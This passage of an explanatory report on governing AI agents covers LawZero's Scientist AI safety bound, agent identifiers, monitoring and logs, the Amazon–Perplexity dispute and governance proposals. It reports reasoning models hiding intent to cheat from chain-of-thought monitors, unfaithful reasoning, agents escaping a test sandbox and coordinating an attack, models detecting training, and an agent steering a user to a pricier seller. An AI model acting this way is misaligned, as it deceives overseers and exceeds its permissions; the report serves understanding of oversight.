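Choosing between the forecasts means choosing what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit criteria that people have audited, such as choosing the forecast with the lower probability of harm. If no forecast would remain correct after publication, the scaffold can release one that comes close. The system as a whole therefore sometimes chooses between outcomes, but it does so in code that people can read.

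### When the scaffold withholds an answer

The scaffold also uses the Predictor to check the Predictor's answers. In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that a certain series of steps will yield 5 grams or more of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a probability of 55%, and the user would learn from this that the recipe is promising. Before releasing the number, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harmful event if the user sees the number and if the user gets no answer.

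The comparison uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and negative below that. In LawZero's example, releasing the answer gives a 30% probability of harm. LawZero does not specify a baseline or a threshold, so suppose the probability of harm without an answer is 1% and the threshold is 2:

- log-odds of harm if the scaffold releases the answer: ln(0.30 / 0.70) ≈ −0.85
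- log-odds of harm if it withholds the answer: ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −4.60
- excess: −0.85 − (−4.60) ≈ 3.75

The excess is above 2, so the scaffold withholds the 55% and returns "noprediction".

With a threshold of 2, the scaffold withholds any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by about 7.4 or more. If the baseline probability of harm is 1%, it withholds answers that raise it to about 7% or more. The rule is strict about rare disasters, since it would block an answer that raised a one-in-a-million risk to eight in a million. It is more lenient when the risk is already high. If the baseline were 10%, the same toxin answer would have an excess of only about 1.35, and the scaffold would release it. Designers would have to consider such cases when setting the threshold. Bengio and colleagues also leave it to people to define the harmful event.

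The rule also assumes that silence is the safe option. That is reasonable when someone asks for a toxin recipe but not when a doctor asks about an overdose, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis. Small risks can also add up. Three answers with an excess of 1.5 each would all pass a threshold of 2, but if their effects on the log-odds added, together they would raise the probability of harm from 1% to about 48%. One remedy the paper suggests is a total risk budget, from which the scaffold deducts a share with each release.

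### The safety bound

A check by the Predictor is only as good as the Predictor. One that underestimated harm would pass its own harmful answers. Training starts from a random network and involves further randomness along the way, so it could end with such a Predictor by chance. Theorem 5.26 of the paper limits how likely this is:

ν_t{Q : Q is dangerous} ≤ C_bad × R_shell

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
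| H | The harmful event that the designers want to prevent, such as the system escaping human oversight |
| A_safe | The largest increase in the log-odds of H that the designers accept over the whole deployment |
| Dangerous | Describes a Predictor that, even with the scaffold's check in place, raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with never answering |
| ν_t | The probability distribution over the Predictors that training could have produced by step t |
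| Loss band | A group of Predictors with nearly the same loss, and so with about the same overall disagreement with the posterior |
| R_shell | The largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks are still random |
| C_bad | The largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band |

Suppose that before training, 1 in a billion Predictors in one band and 3 in a billion in another are dangerous, and that training multiplies these fractions by at most 100. Then R_shell is 3 in a billion, C_bad is 100, and the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most 3 in 10 million.

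At any step of training, the Predictor belongs to exactly one band, and in every band the dangerous fraction is at most C_bad × R_shell. This proves that the bound holds whichever band the Predictor is in, but the result is reassuring only if C_bad and R_shell are both small, and nobody can currently calculate either.

The argument that C_bad is small rests on consequence-invariance. Unlike reward training, the Predictor's training has no signal that depends on the effects of its outputs, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only if they happened to share some feature with Predictors that are easy to train. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for this by checking whether the quantities that guide training also predict which Predictors are dangerous.

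The theorem also measures risk by the posterior, not by what would really happen. If the data contain no sign that a substance is poisonous, a Predictor that helps people make it does not count as dangerous. For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result, which assumes that a system using the exact posterior would be acceptably safe. If the Predictor approaches the posterior as training goes on, the system's risk approaches that of the posterior. However, this result does not cover Predictors that have yet to reach the posterior, which include any real Predictor.

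### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell applies to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. In the paper's example, the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to many users who were healthy at first. With 100 users and 100 critical turns per user, the Predictor would have to wrongly rate all 10,000 replies as safe for the harm to happen. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

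Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale. The theorem does not assume independence, and without it the number can be very different. A Predictor that had learned that flattery is harmless might misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If 1% of Predictors had this misconception, at least 1% would be dangerous. The design requires a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm, so a misconception like this should raise the loss and become less common during training, but only experiments could show whether it would become rare enough.

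An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. It treats a Predictor's errors on d questions as an arrow in d-dimensional space, whose length corresponds to the loss. Suppose a harm depends on only m of the questions. A randomly chosen arrow has on average a share b = m/d of its squared length in those m dimensions, and the chance that this share reaches some higher value v is at most:

exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b))])

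If 100 of 10,000 questions matter, the average share of random errors that fall on those 100 is 1%. The chance that the share is 5% or more is below 1 in 10⁸⁹. The more questions there are, the less likely random errors are to concentrate on the few that matter.

However, a trained network's errors do not point in random directions. The appendix acknowledges that the argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where many different networks have almost the same loss. The shared misconception about flattery might be an example, if correcting it barely changed the total score.

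A more worrying possibility is an inner optimiser, a part of the network that pursues a goal training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter, because an inner optimiser would still need to produce the same rare pattern of errors, which the bound covers. They are right about the bound, but an inner optimiser would be very good at coordinating errors, so the rarity of inner optimisers among random networks is not very informative. The argument then depends on the assumption behind C_bad, that training does not make them much more common.

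Researchers could look for evidence against the argument by training many Predictors from different random starts, comparing those with similar losses, and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none wouldn't confirm it, since it could have missed some. Sampling networks at random would also find hardly any with a low loss, because almost all random networks are very poor predictors. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics for estimating the number of rare states may help.

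### What the authors leave out

Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to goals that arise inside the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, also calls it a formal case resting on assumptions and not an absolute guarantee. They leave out:

- **Misuse.** A person could use a perfectly honest Predictor to plan a crime. The scaffold's check might stop some attempts, as in the toxin example, but the theorem does not promise that it will.
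- **Honest mistakes.** The Predictor may lack the data or computing power to recognise a hazard. One such mistake could be enough to release a working toxin recipe, whereas the argument from rarity is about harms that need many errors to line up.
- **Larger agentic systems.** The paper permits scaffolds that make the whole system an agent, but does not show that such systems would be safe.

It also sets aside deliberate attacks on the training data and deployments where several Predictors interact. The announcement goes further than the paper by saying there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may hold for training, where a more accurate Predictor is also better at recognising harm. But once the system is in use, a lower threshold would make it withhold more answers, including some that are useful and harmless.

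### Experiments and prototypes so far

No results from a trained Scientist AI Predictor appear to have been published as of early December 2026. Bengio and colleagues propose testing their assumptions by asking a Predictor matched questions about whether something is true and whether someone claimed it, to check that it does not confuse the two. Another test is to translate or rephrase a question and see whether the probability stays the same. They also suggest further training an existing language model with their method. The result would not be a true Scientist AI, since the model would already have learned to imitate people, but the experiment could show whether the method makes a model more honest or better at reasoning.

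The experiments listed on LawZero's *Research* page study existing language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, either by switching off parts of the activity or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could all identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have switched off parts of models' activity during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in service, so a model might be able to work out whether it is in training. This is relevant to the worry that agents behave well only under test, but it is not evidence about whether Scientist AI would work.

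LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026, it announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to develop Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

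## Identifiers, monitoring and logs as ways to see what agents do

While LawZero develops Scientist AI, companies are already running agents for paying customers. The second proposal is to make those agents' behaviour visible. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can manage behaviour they can't observe, or work out who is to blame for it. They define visibility as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how.

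People have the same difficulty when they delegate to each other. Shareholders can't watch every decision a company's managers make, so they rely on audits, annual reports and the power to dismiss them. Citizens can ask to see government records. The problem is more pressing with AI agents, because they can take several consequential steps before anyone notices the first.

Some harms would not be visible to someone watching a single agent. A hiring agent that screens applications, conducts interviews and chooses staff might be slightly biased, and the bias might show up only in figures from many companies over several years. Trading programs that each behave sensibly can together cause a market crash. Agents can also start other agents to do parts of a job. Someone who wants to stop a malfunctioning agent then has to find all the agents it started, and Chan and colleagues point out that there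 are no good methods for telling when an agent has created another.

Testing before release would miss much of this, because users and deployers later change an agent by connecting new tools or writing a different scaffold. The paper therefore focuses on agents in use, including those that a bank or cloud company builds for itself. It sets out options but does not call for anyone to adopt them immediately. It also acknowledges that visibility is not enough, since the people an agent harms may have no power to stop it.

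To see what an identifier, a monitor and a log would each contain, suppose Ines asks an agent to buy two concert tickets for at most $150 in total. The deployer runs the agent on its own servers, and the agent buys from a ticket site.

### Agent identifiers

An identifier shows that an AI agent is involved, and it can also show which agent it is and whose. Its form depends on the output. An image can carry a watermark, and a request to a website can carry a line of text in its header, the part of the message that describes the sender. The deployer attaches the identifier and may mark only the outputs that matter. Ines's agent might look at the seating plan without an identifier and add one when it places the order.

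In the simplest version, the identifier would state only that an AI agent placed the order. The ticket site could then count the seats that agents buy, but if one agent bought 400, the site couldn't say which. A unique number would solve that. The deployer could also link the number to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, which might cover:

- **The underlying system:** the model, its results on safety tests and any past incidents.
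- **This particular agent:** its goal (two tickets for at most $150), its tools and permissions, and whether a person or another agent started it.
- **The people and companies behind it:** Ines, the deployer and the developers.

Different readers can see different parts. The ticket site might get only the number and the deployer's name, while Ines's bank also gets the spending limit. If buyers complained of fraud, a regulator could match the number to the card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

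Almost everything on the card is also information about Ines. A site that knows her limit is $150 has an incentive to offer her seats for $149. The paper suggests that riskier activities should require more information. Buying a concert ticket carries little risk, so there is little reason to put her name on the card.

*IDs for AI Systems*, which Chan, Kolt and colleagues published later in 2024, develops the idea with an analogy from aviation. An ID can identify one Boeing 747 and also lead an investigator to information about other 747s. The paper proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID linked to safety certificates, past incidents and a contact who can shut the system down. According to the paper, IDs are most worthwhile where a system can have large effects, for example by moving money or contacting people.

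Agents are harder to count than aircraft, though. If Ines's agent starts two helper agents to compare prices, the deployer has to decide whether all three share an ID, and an investigator would need to know which rule the deployer followed.

### Signed requests and delegated authority

Plain text identifiers are easy to fake. Browsers already send websites a short description of themselves, known as a user-agent string, and any program can send the string that belongs to another. Cryptographic signatures make impersonation much harder. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, proposed a version for bots and agents called Web Bot Auth. It works roughly as follows:

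1. The deployer creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent sends a request, the deployer's software uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers chosen parts of the request, such as the name of the receiving site and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The ticket site fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if somebody has altered the signed parts or used a different key, or if the signature has expired.

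Someone who copied the signature couldn't use it on another site, because the signature covers the site's name. OpenAI adopted this kind of signing for its ChatGPT agent in 2025.

A valid signature shows which company's key signed the request, but not whether Ines wanted any tickets. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues propose a way to show that she gave permission. They extend the protocols behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", which already let one program act on a person's account without learning her password. Ines's agent would present signed digital documents called tokens. One identifies her, another describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do. Ines's delegation token might allow one order on this site before midnight, for at most two tickets and $150.

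The ticket site could refuse anything outside those terms without interpreting Ines's original sentence. But an agent can stay within its permission and still make a bad purchase. If a fraudulent seller's page tricked the agent into buying fake tickets for $140, the signatures would all still be valid.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Wei and colleagues, treats IDs and delegation as parts of a larger set of shared systems, comparable to the protocols that secure web traffic. Some of these systems would separate agents' traffic from people's, so a site could block malfunctioning agents without affecting human customers. Others would collect incident reports or reverse an agent's actions, so the ticket site could cancel the 400 orders and put the seats back on sale.

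The US standards agency, NIST, is working on agent identity. Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future*, an August post on the agency's cybersecurity blog, that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) set out principles for the systems that would manage those identities in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, part of a series on identity, authentication and authorization. In the ticket example, identity is which agent is acting, authentication is proof of that identity, and authorization is what Ines has allowed the agent to do.

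Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Real-time monitoring

A real-time monitor checks an agent's actions while it runs and can flag or block them. This is mostly automatic, because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to follow. Suppose Ines's agent finds two seats at $70 each, and the site adds $24 in fees at checkout. The total is now $164, so the deployer's monitor holds the order and prompts her to approve or cancel it. The ticket site can also run a monitor, perhaps to enforce a limit of four tickets per customer.

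Monitoring doesn't require anyone to keep a record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app that deletes an abusive message without saving the conversation. This matters to businesses with trade secrets, and some cloud companies already offered language models on such terms in 2024. (The terms were not always literal. Google's "no-logging" option kept logs for 72 hours.)

The least intrusive monitors check only a few facts, such as the price and the seller's name. Others read all the agent's inputs and outputs, which lets them detect an attempt to send Ines's card number to a stranger but also exposes her messages to the monitor. More checking also means more interruptions. If a monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000 and a job takes 50 actions, it will interrupt about 5% of harmless jobs. Chan and colleagues suggest letting users ask for a person to review any action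 taken against their agent.

Some misconduct is visible only to a monitor that combines information from many agents. For example, 300 agents might each buy four tickets for the same reseller. Each order would be within the ticket site's limit, but together they would take 1,200 seats. A monitor could use identifiers to link the orders if it had access to data from all 300 agents. If several companies ran the agents, they would have to share information about their customers, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

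A monitor also has to recognise a problem at once. That is feasible for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools, but a hiring agent's slight bias would not show in any single decision. An ordinary software monitor is also of little use if the agent can switch it off. Jadhav (2026) reported in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that the chipmaker Nvidia now offers a platform that combines software controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. A separate hardware monitor should be harder to disable for an agent that has taken control of the software around it.

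### Activity logs

People read an activity log afterwards to find out what went wrong and whose choices led to it. The log can include the agent's inputs, outputs and actions. If Ines complains that she paid $164, the deployer's log should contain her $150 limit, the warning about fees and her reply. The ticket site can keep its own log, but it would contain different information.

| Information | Deployer's log | Ticket site's log |
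|---|---|---|
| Ines's request and her $150 limit | Yes | Only if the agent card includes them |
| Prices the agent found on other sites | Yes | No |
| The seats and the price paid | Yes | Yes |
| The warning about fees and Ines's reply | Yes | No |
| Orders for the same concert from other companies' agents | No | Yes, if the site can recognise them |

An investigator looking into a complaint from Ines would go to the deployer, while one looking into mass buying would do better to go to the ticket site.

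A sparse log might record only that the agent bought two tickets for $164 with the user's approval. A full log would include every page the agent read, every tool it used and every change to its stored memory. Full logs make it easier to trace a fault, but they cost more to keep and take more expertise to read. Deployers also need to keep logs for a long time, perhaps for years after the agent has stopped running, because some harms emerge slowly. The European Union's AI Act requires log-keeping for certain systems.

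The privacy objection is strongest for activity logs. A person who uses an agent for much of her daily life leaves a record of it with one company, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a log of an agent's activities might amount to a log of its user's. They warn that governments or deployers could use these logs for surveillance, which might be easier than watching people directly because a deployer sees everything its agents do.

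Their main answer is to restrict who can read what. Some readers might see only totals, such as the number of tickets agents bought in March, while others might see individual records, with or without names. Access can also range from the whole collection to single records that somebody has shown a compelling need to see. The US regulator of futures markets, for example, collects identifying information only about traders whose positions exceed a threshold. A concert promoter worried about resellers could start with totals, and only an investigator with evidence against a particular buyer would need the name.

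These restrictions would prevent much casual snooping. They offer less protection against a burglar or a future government, because the full record still exists. Removing names may not hide someone's identity if her log includes her journeys and medical appointments. The only dependable protection is to collect less data or delete it sooner, but either would make it harder to investigate harms that develop slowly.

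### Reading the agent's reasoning

A deployer can also log a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, or let a monitor read that reasoning as it appears. Suppose Ines's agent had bought the $164 tickets without asking. The action log would show that it exceeded the limit. The chain of thought might show whether it had overlooked the fees or noticed them and decided she would want the seats anyway. A developer would correct these two faults differently.

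The method can also reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another doing coding tasks. The monitor caught much more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the working model during training whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped stating the intention in its reasoning.

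Readable reasoning can be incomplete even when nobody has penalised it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added hints to test questions and identified the cases where a model used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes, gives two reasons why the method works at all. A model may need to write down its working to solve a hard problem, much as a person needs paper for long division. Models also tend to reason in ordinary language even when they don't need to, because they learned from human writing. The paper calls the opportunity fragile and lists several ways to lose it:

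- More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from readable language, since a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep it readable.
- Developers could train models to produce reasoning that looks good to readers, which might teach them to hide things.
- New designs could reason in the network's internal numbers and write nothing down.
- A model that knows about the monitor could learn to write with the monitor in mind.

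The first reason is more reassuring, because a model can't easily give up something it needs. But that reason applies mainly to complicated plans. An agent could decide to overspend by $14 without writing anything down. A monitor could also mistake an excuse for an honest misunderstanding. Bengio, Metger and Baum call this kind of excuse motivated reasoning.

Chains of thought raise their own privacy problem because they can contain guesses about the user. Ines's agent might write that she seems to be recovering from an operation and would prefer a seat near the exit. She never told the ticket site about an operation, and she might not want the agent's deployer to store that guess.

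### Agents that users run themselves

So far, the deployer has attached the identifier, run the main monitor and kept the fullest log. If Ines downloads an open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone copy and run, and connects it to a browser on her own computer, no company does these things. Her agent carries an identifier only if she adds one, and she can delete the log whenever she likes. A criminal could choose this setup to avoid notice.

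Chan and colleagues consider two other groups of companies. The first is compute providers, which rent out the computers that many businesses use. A reseller running 5,000 agents would probably rent capacity from one, and the provider could ask for proof that the reseller had identifiers and logs in place. But the provider would first have to work out that the rented machines were running agents, and it would never learn about one agent on Ines's laptop. Chan and colleagues also warn that, because a few companies dominate the market, letting them monitor their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

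Providers of the tools and services that agents need could also require identifiers. A bank, for example, could refuse any agent without an identifier from a trusted deployer. This would affect agents wherever they run, unless they pretended to be people. A site could respond with tests to tell humans from software, but these tests stop working as models improve. It could also demand proof of identity for risky actions, but an agent might present a forged or stolen document, and honest people would have to identify themselves more often. Chan and colleagues suggest looking for ways for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are.

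If every useful site accepted agents only from certified deployers, users would have to choose among those companies even if they all logged far too much or worked poorly in the users' language. The paper's proposed remedy is modeled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free security certificates. A similar body could certify identifiers for people who run their own agents. That would reduce the cost, but a certificate would show only that an identifier is valid, so site operators who want assurance about an agent's security might still prefer a well-known company.

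A narrower requirement would do less damage. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with services where misuse is most dangerous, such as platforms for handling pathogens, and covering businesses before private individuals. Courts or regulators could also treat people more leniently after an accident if their agents had followed a voluntary standard. These measures would do little to stop a determined criminal, as Chan and colleagues concede for voluntary standards, but they would leave most people free to run an agent at home.

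### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have disputed for more than a year what obligations an agent has to the websites it visits. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop for the user. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages as any other browser would. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

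An agent in a browser uses the same links and buttons as a person, so, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out, it works whether or not the site's operator agrees. As in the ticket example, Perplexity could see the task and the screenshots, while Amazon saw what looked like a customer using a browser.

Amazon wanted Perplexity's agent, Comet, to identify itself. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, in violation of Amazon's conditions of use, which require agents to be open about what they are. He wrote that this openness lets a site monitor agents and restrict those that put customers' data at risk, and he cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet through malicious links. He also complained that Comet might not choose the best price and didn't offer to add a purchase to an existing delivery.

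Amazon had recognised Comet anyway and, on 19 August 2025, put up a technical barrier against it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got past the barrier, according to the lawsuit Amazon filed in November, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

CX Dive, a trade publication, reported that Perplexity called the lawsuit a threat to user choice and said that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". Perplexity also had grounds to question Amazon's motives, because Amazon was developing its own shopping assistants, including Rufus and Buy For Me, as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) noted. Once an agent has to identify itself, a site can shut it out for any reason, including that it competes with the site's own product.

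Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 the district judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but not Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. An appeals court put the order on hold about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

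On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. It held that the Assistant is a tool and that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision. In another brief, the Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had warned that Amazon's reading would discourage public-interest journalism and research, according to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*.

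*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the ruling concerns only the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws, on the facts of this case. The court did not decide that agents may conceal what they are. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. In comments published with the article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how this affects those customers, since Amazon might now have claims against them.

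Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal, and on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and in it Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, partly because it doesn't identify itself while browsing. As of early December 2026, the case is back with the district court, the new claims appear undecided, and no injunction bars Comet from Amazon.

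On 30 November, Chen (2026) reported in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* that Perplexity faces a separate lawsuit over whether the setting that controls Comet's access to browsing history works. If the allegation is true, users had less control than they thought over what the agent could read, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on deployers to hold the fullest records.

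Signed requests let an agent prove its identity, but they would not have settled the dispute with Amazon, because Perplexity objected to giving Amazon the power to turn its agent away. The ruling gives companies a legal reason to run agents through the user's computer, where websites have the most trouble recognising them. A rule that required agents to identify themselves but limited a site's right to refuse them would address part of each company's complaint. Without a rule like this, a company that labels its shopping agent makes the agent easier to block and may get nothing in return.

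## Proposals from developers and scholars for governing agents

The third proposal is to give everyone involved, from the developer to the user, duties that settle who should have prevented a harm and who should pay for it. Information about an agent's behaviour isn't enough to settle these questions. Amazon, for example, knew that Perplexity's Comet was visiting its site, but the two companies still couldn't agree on what Perplexity owed Amazon.

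Supporters of governing agents point out that agents are useful and already on the market. People have long handed work to employees, lawyers and brokers they can't fully supervise, and rules about duties and liability make that tolerable. Shared rules also help with competitive pressure, which no careful company can remove alone. If one software firm lets an agent write code unsupervised, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, even if all of them would prefer to go slower. A duty that applies to every firm makes skipping checks less profitable.

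### OpenAI's seven practices

OpenAI published an early template, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, in December 2023, when agents could do far less than they can now. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, and the deployer could have required the user's approval for purchases. The user could have denied the agent access to her money, and the airline could have checked that a person wanted the ticket. Any of them could have prevented the loss, so each can blame the others.

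The paper's answer is to agree in advance on what a prudent developer, deployer and user would do, so that after an accident people can see who fell short. At least one person or company should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. The paper offers seven practices as a starting point, each with questions it leaves open:

1. Test whether the agent suits the task. Small error rates add up, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. One company building an agent to fix cloud computing problems tested its information gathering, calculations and reasoning separately. Nobody knew how much testing was enough.
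2. Limit what the agent can do, and require approval for costly actions. The cake assistant might buy flour freely but need a yes for a plane ticket. The open question is how to stop busy users from approving everything without reading it.
3. Give the agent sensible defaults. It could assume that users would rather not spend money, and ask when an instruction is unclear. The paper doesn't settle who is responsible for these defaults when a deployer uses a model in a way its developer never intended.
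4. Let the user see what the agent is doing. If the assistant's reasoning mentions flights to Tokyo, she can stop it before it pays. It was unclear whether deployers should have to show users all of an agent's reasoning.
5. Use a second AI system to monitor the first. It could flag a flight as an odd way to buy cream cheese. But a malicious web page that hijacks the agent might also hijack the monitor when the monitor reads it, and it was unclear how to test a monitor against an agent more intelligent than itself.
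6. Make the agent traceable to a person, for instance with an agent identifier. The paper asks how anyone would verify one.
7. Make sure people can stop the agent. If a user halts an assistant that has sent two of five meeting invitations, a script prepared in advance could warn the two guests. Stopping the agent should also stop any helpers it has started. The paper asks when someone other than the user may shut an agent down.

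Shavit and colleagues say that these practices would not be enough even for the systems of 2023, and that defending agents against hijackers will require separate practices.

Several of the seven proposals have since become common in shopping agents. Providers now use confirmation prompts, purchase limits and action logs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. They have a legal reason to do so, because in most US states a buyer may be able to cancel an agent's purchase if she had no chance to prevent or correct an error. Agents identify themselves less consistently, as Amazon's complaints about Comet and Muse show.

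Confining agents has proved harder. The 2023 paper warned that existing sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) might not hold very capable agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the research organisation METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate and that about 700 had carried out the attack. Requiring users to confirm purchases does not prevent this kind of failure.

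### Lessons from human agents

Many of these difficulties also arise with human agents. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal, and they study what goes wrong when her agent has different interests or knows more than she does. Courts have developed law on the same relationship. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies this economics and law to an AI agent instructed to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000.

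The user can't easily tell beforehand whether the agent is good at retail, or afterwards whether it made its profit honestly. A human agent has to tell the principal the important facts, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows". The instruction also leaves the agent's authority vague, since it doesn't specify which goods to sell or how to advertise them. The law expects a human agent to fill such gaps in the way the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes to ask the principal.

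Loyalty is harder to check. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the more expensive offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. This would breach a human agent's duty of loyalty, but the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

The same problems arise when an agent delegates work to subagents. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal has consented, or in an emergency when the agent can't reach the principal. An AI agent might start several subagents to run the online shop without the user knowing about any of them.

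Kolt uses agency law as an analogy, without suggesting that it already applies to software. The standard American summary of that law, from 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The analogy is weakest on enforcement. An employer can pay a broker a commission, sue him or ruin his reputation, but an AI agent has no use for money, owns nothing that a court could take and feels no shame. Developers could build an agent that valued having money, but its interests might then conflict with its user's, which is the problem agency law tries to solve. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they aren't competent, which incentives wouldn't fix.

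Rewards in training work somewhat like pay, and they can go wrong in the same way as the nail factory's quotas. But the developer controls them and normally applies them before the user has chosen a task. The user can't offer the agent a bonus or withhold its wages. She can switch it off, although that may be expensive if her business depends on it. In other ways an AI agent is easier to supervise than an employee. Developers can make it record everything it does, and they can run experiments on it that nobody could run on a person.

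If an agent doesn't respond to payment, lawsuits or disgrace, those pressures have to be applied to companies, which do respond to them. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) argues that developers and deployers of consumer agents should owe a duty of loyalty, particularly in areas such as finance and health care. In the shopping example, the company that steered the user to the $450 offer would have broken that duty, but somebody would still have to discover the cheaper offer. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer can make an agent favour certain retailers through instructions the user never sees. A duty of loyalty therefore needs to be accompanied by a duty of disclosure.

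Kolt also wants agents to serve interests beyond those of their users. Otherwise, an agent running an online shop might stock products that sell well but do severe environmental damage. This is hard to combine with loyalty, since a loyal agent puts its user first, and Kolt leaves open how to balance the two.

### Matching duties to an agent's profile

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose setting the duties for each agent according to a profile that grades its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much the agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. The other three dimensions are also among the AI Agent Index's criteria. The autonomy grades are separate from the five levels based on the user's role.

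They grade several systems, including a Waymo self-driving car and the 2024 language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools. The last column applies their recommendations for each dimension.

| Dimension | Waymo car | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | What follows for their duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | 3 | The car needs continuous monitoring and an override. Claude needs a person's input on critical decisions. |
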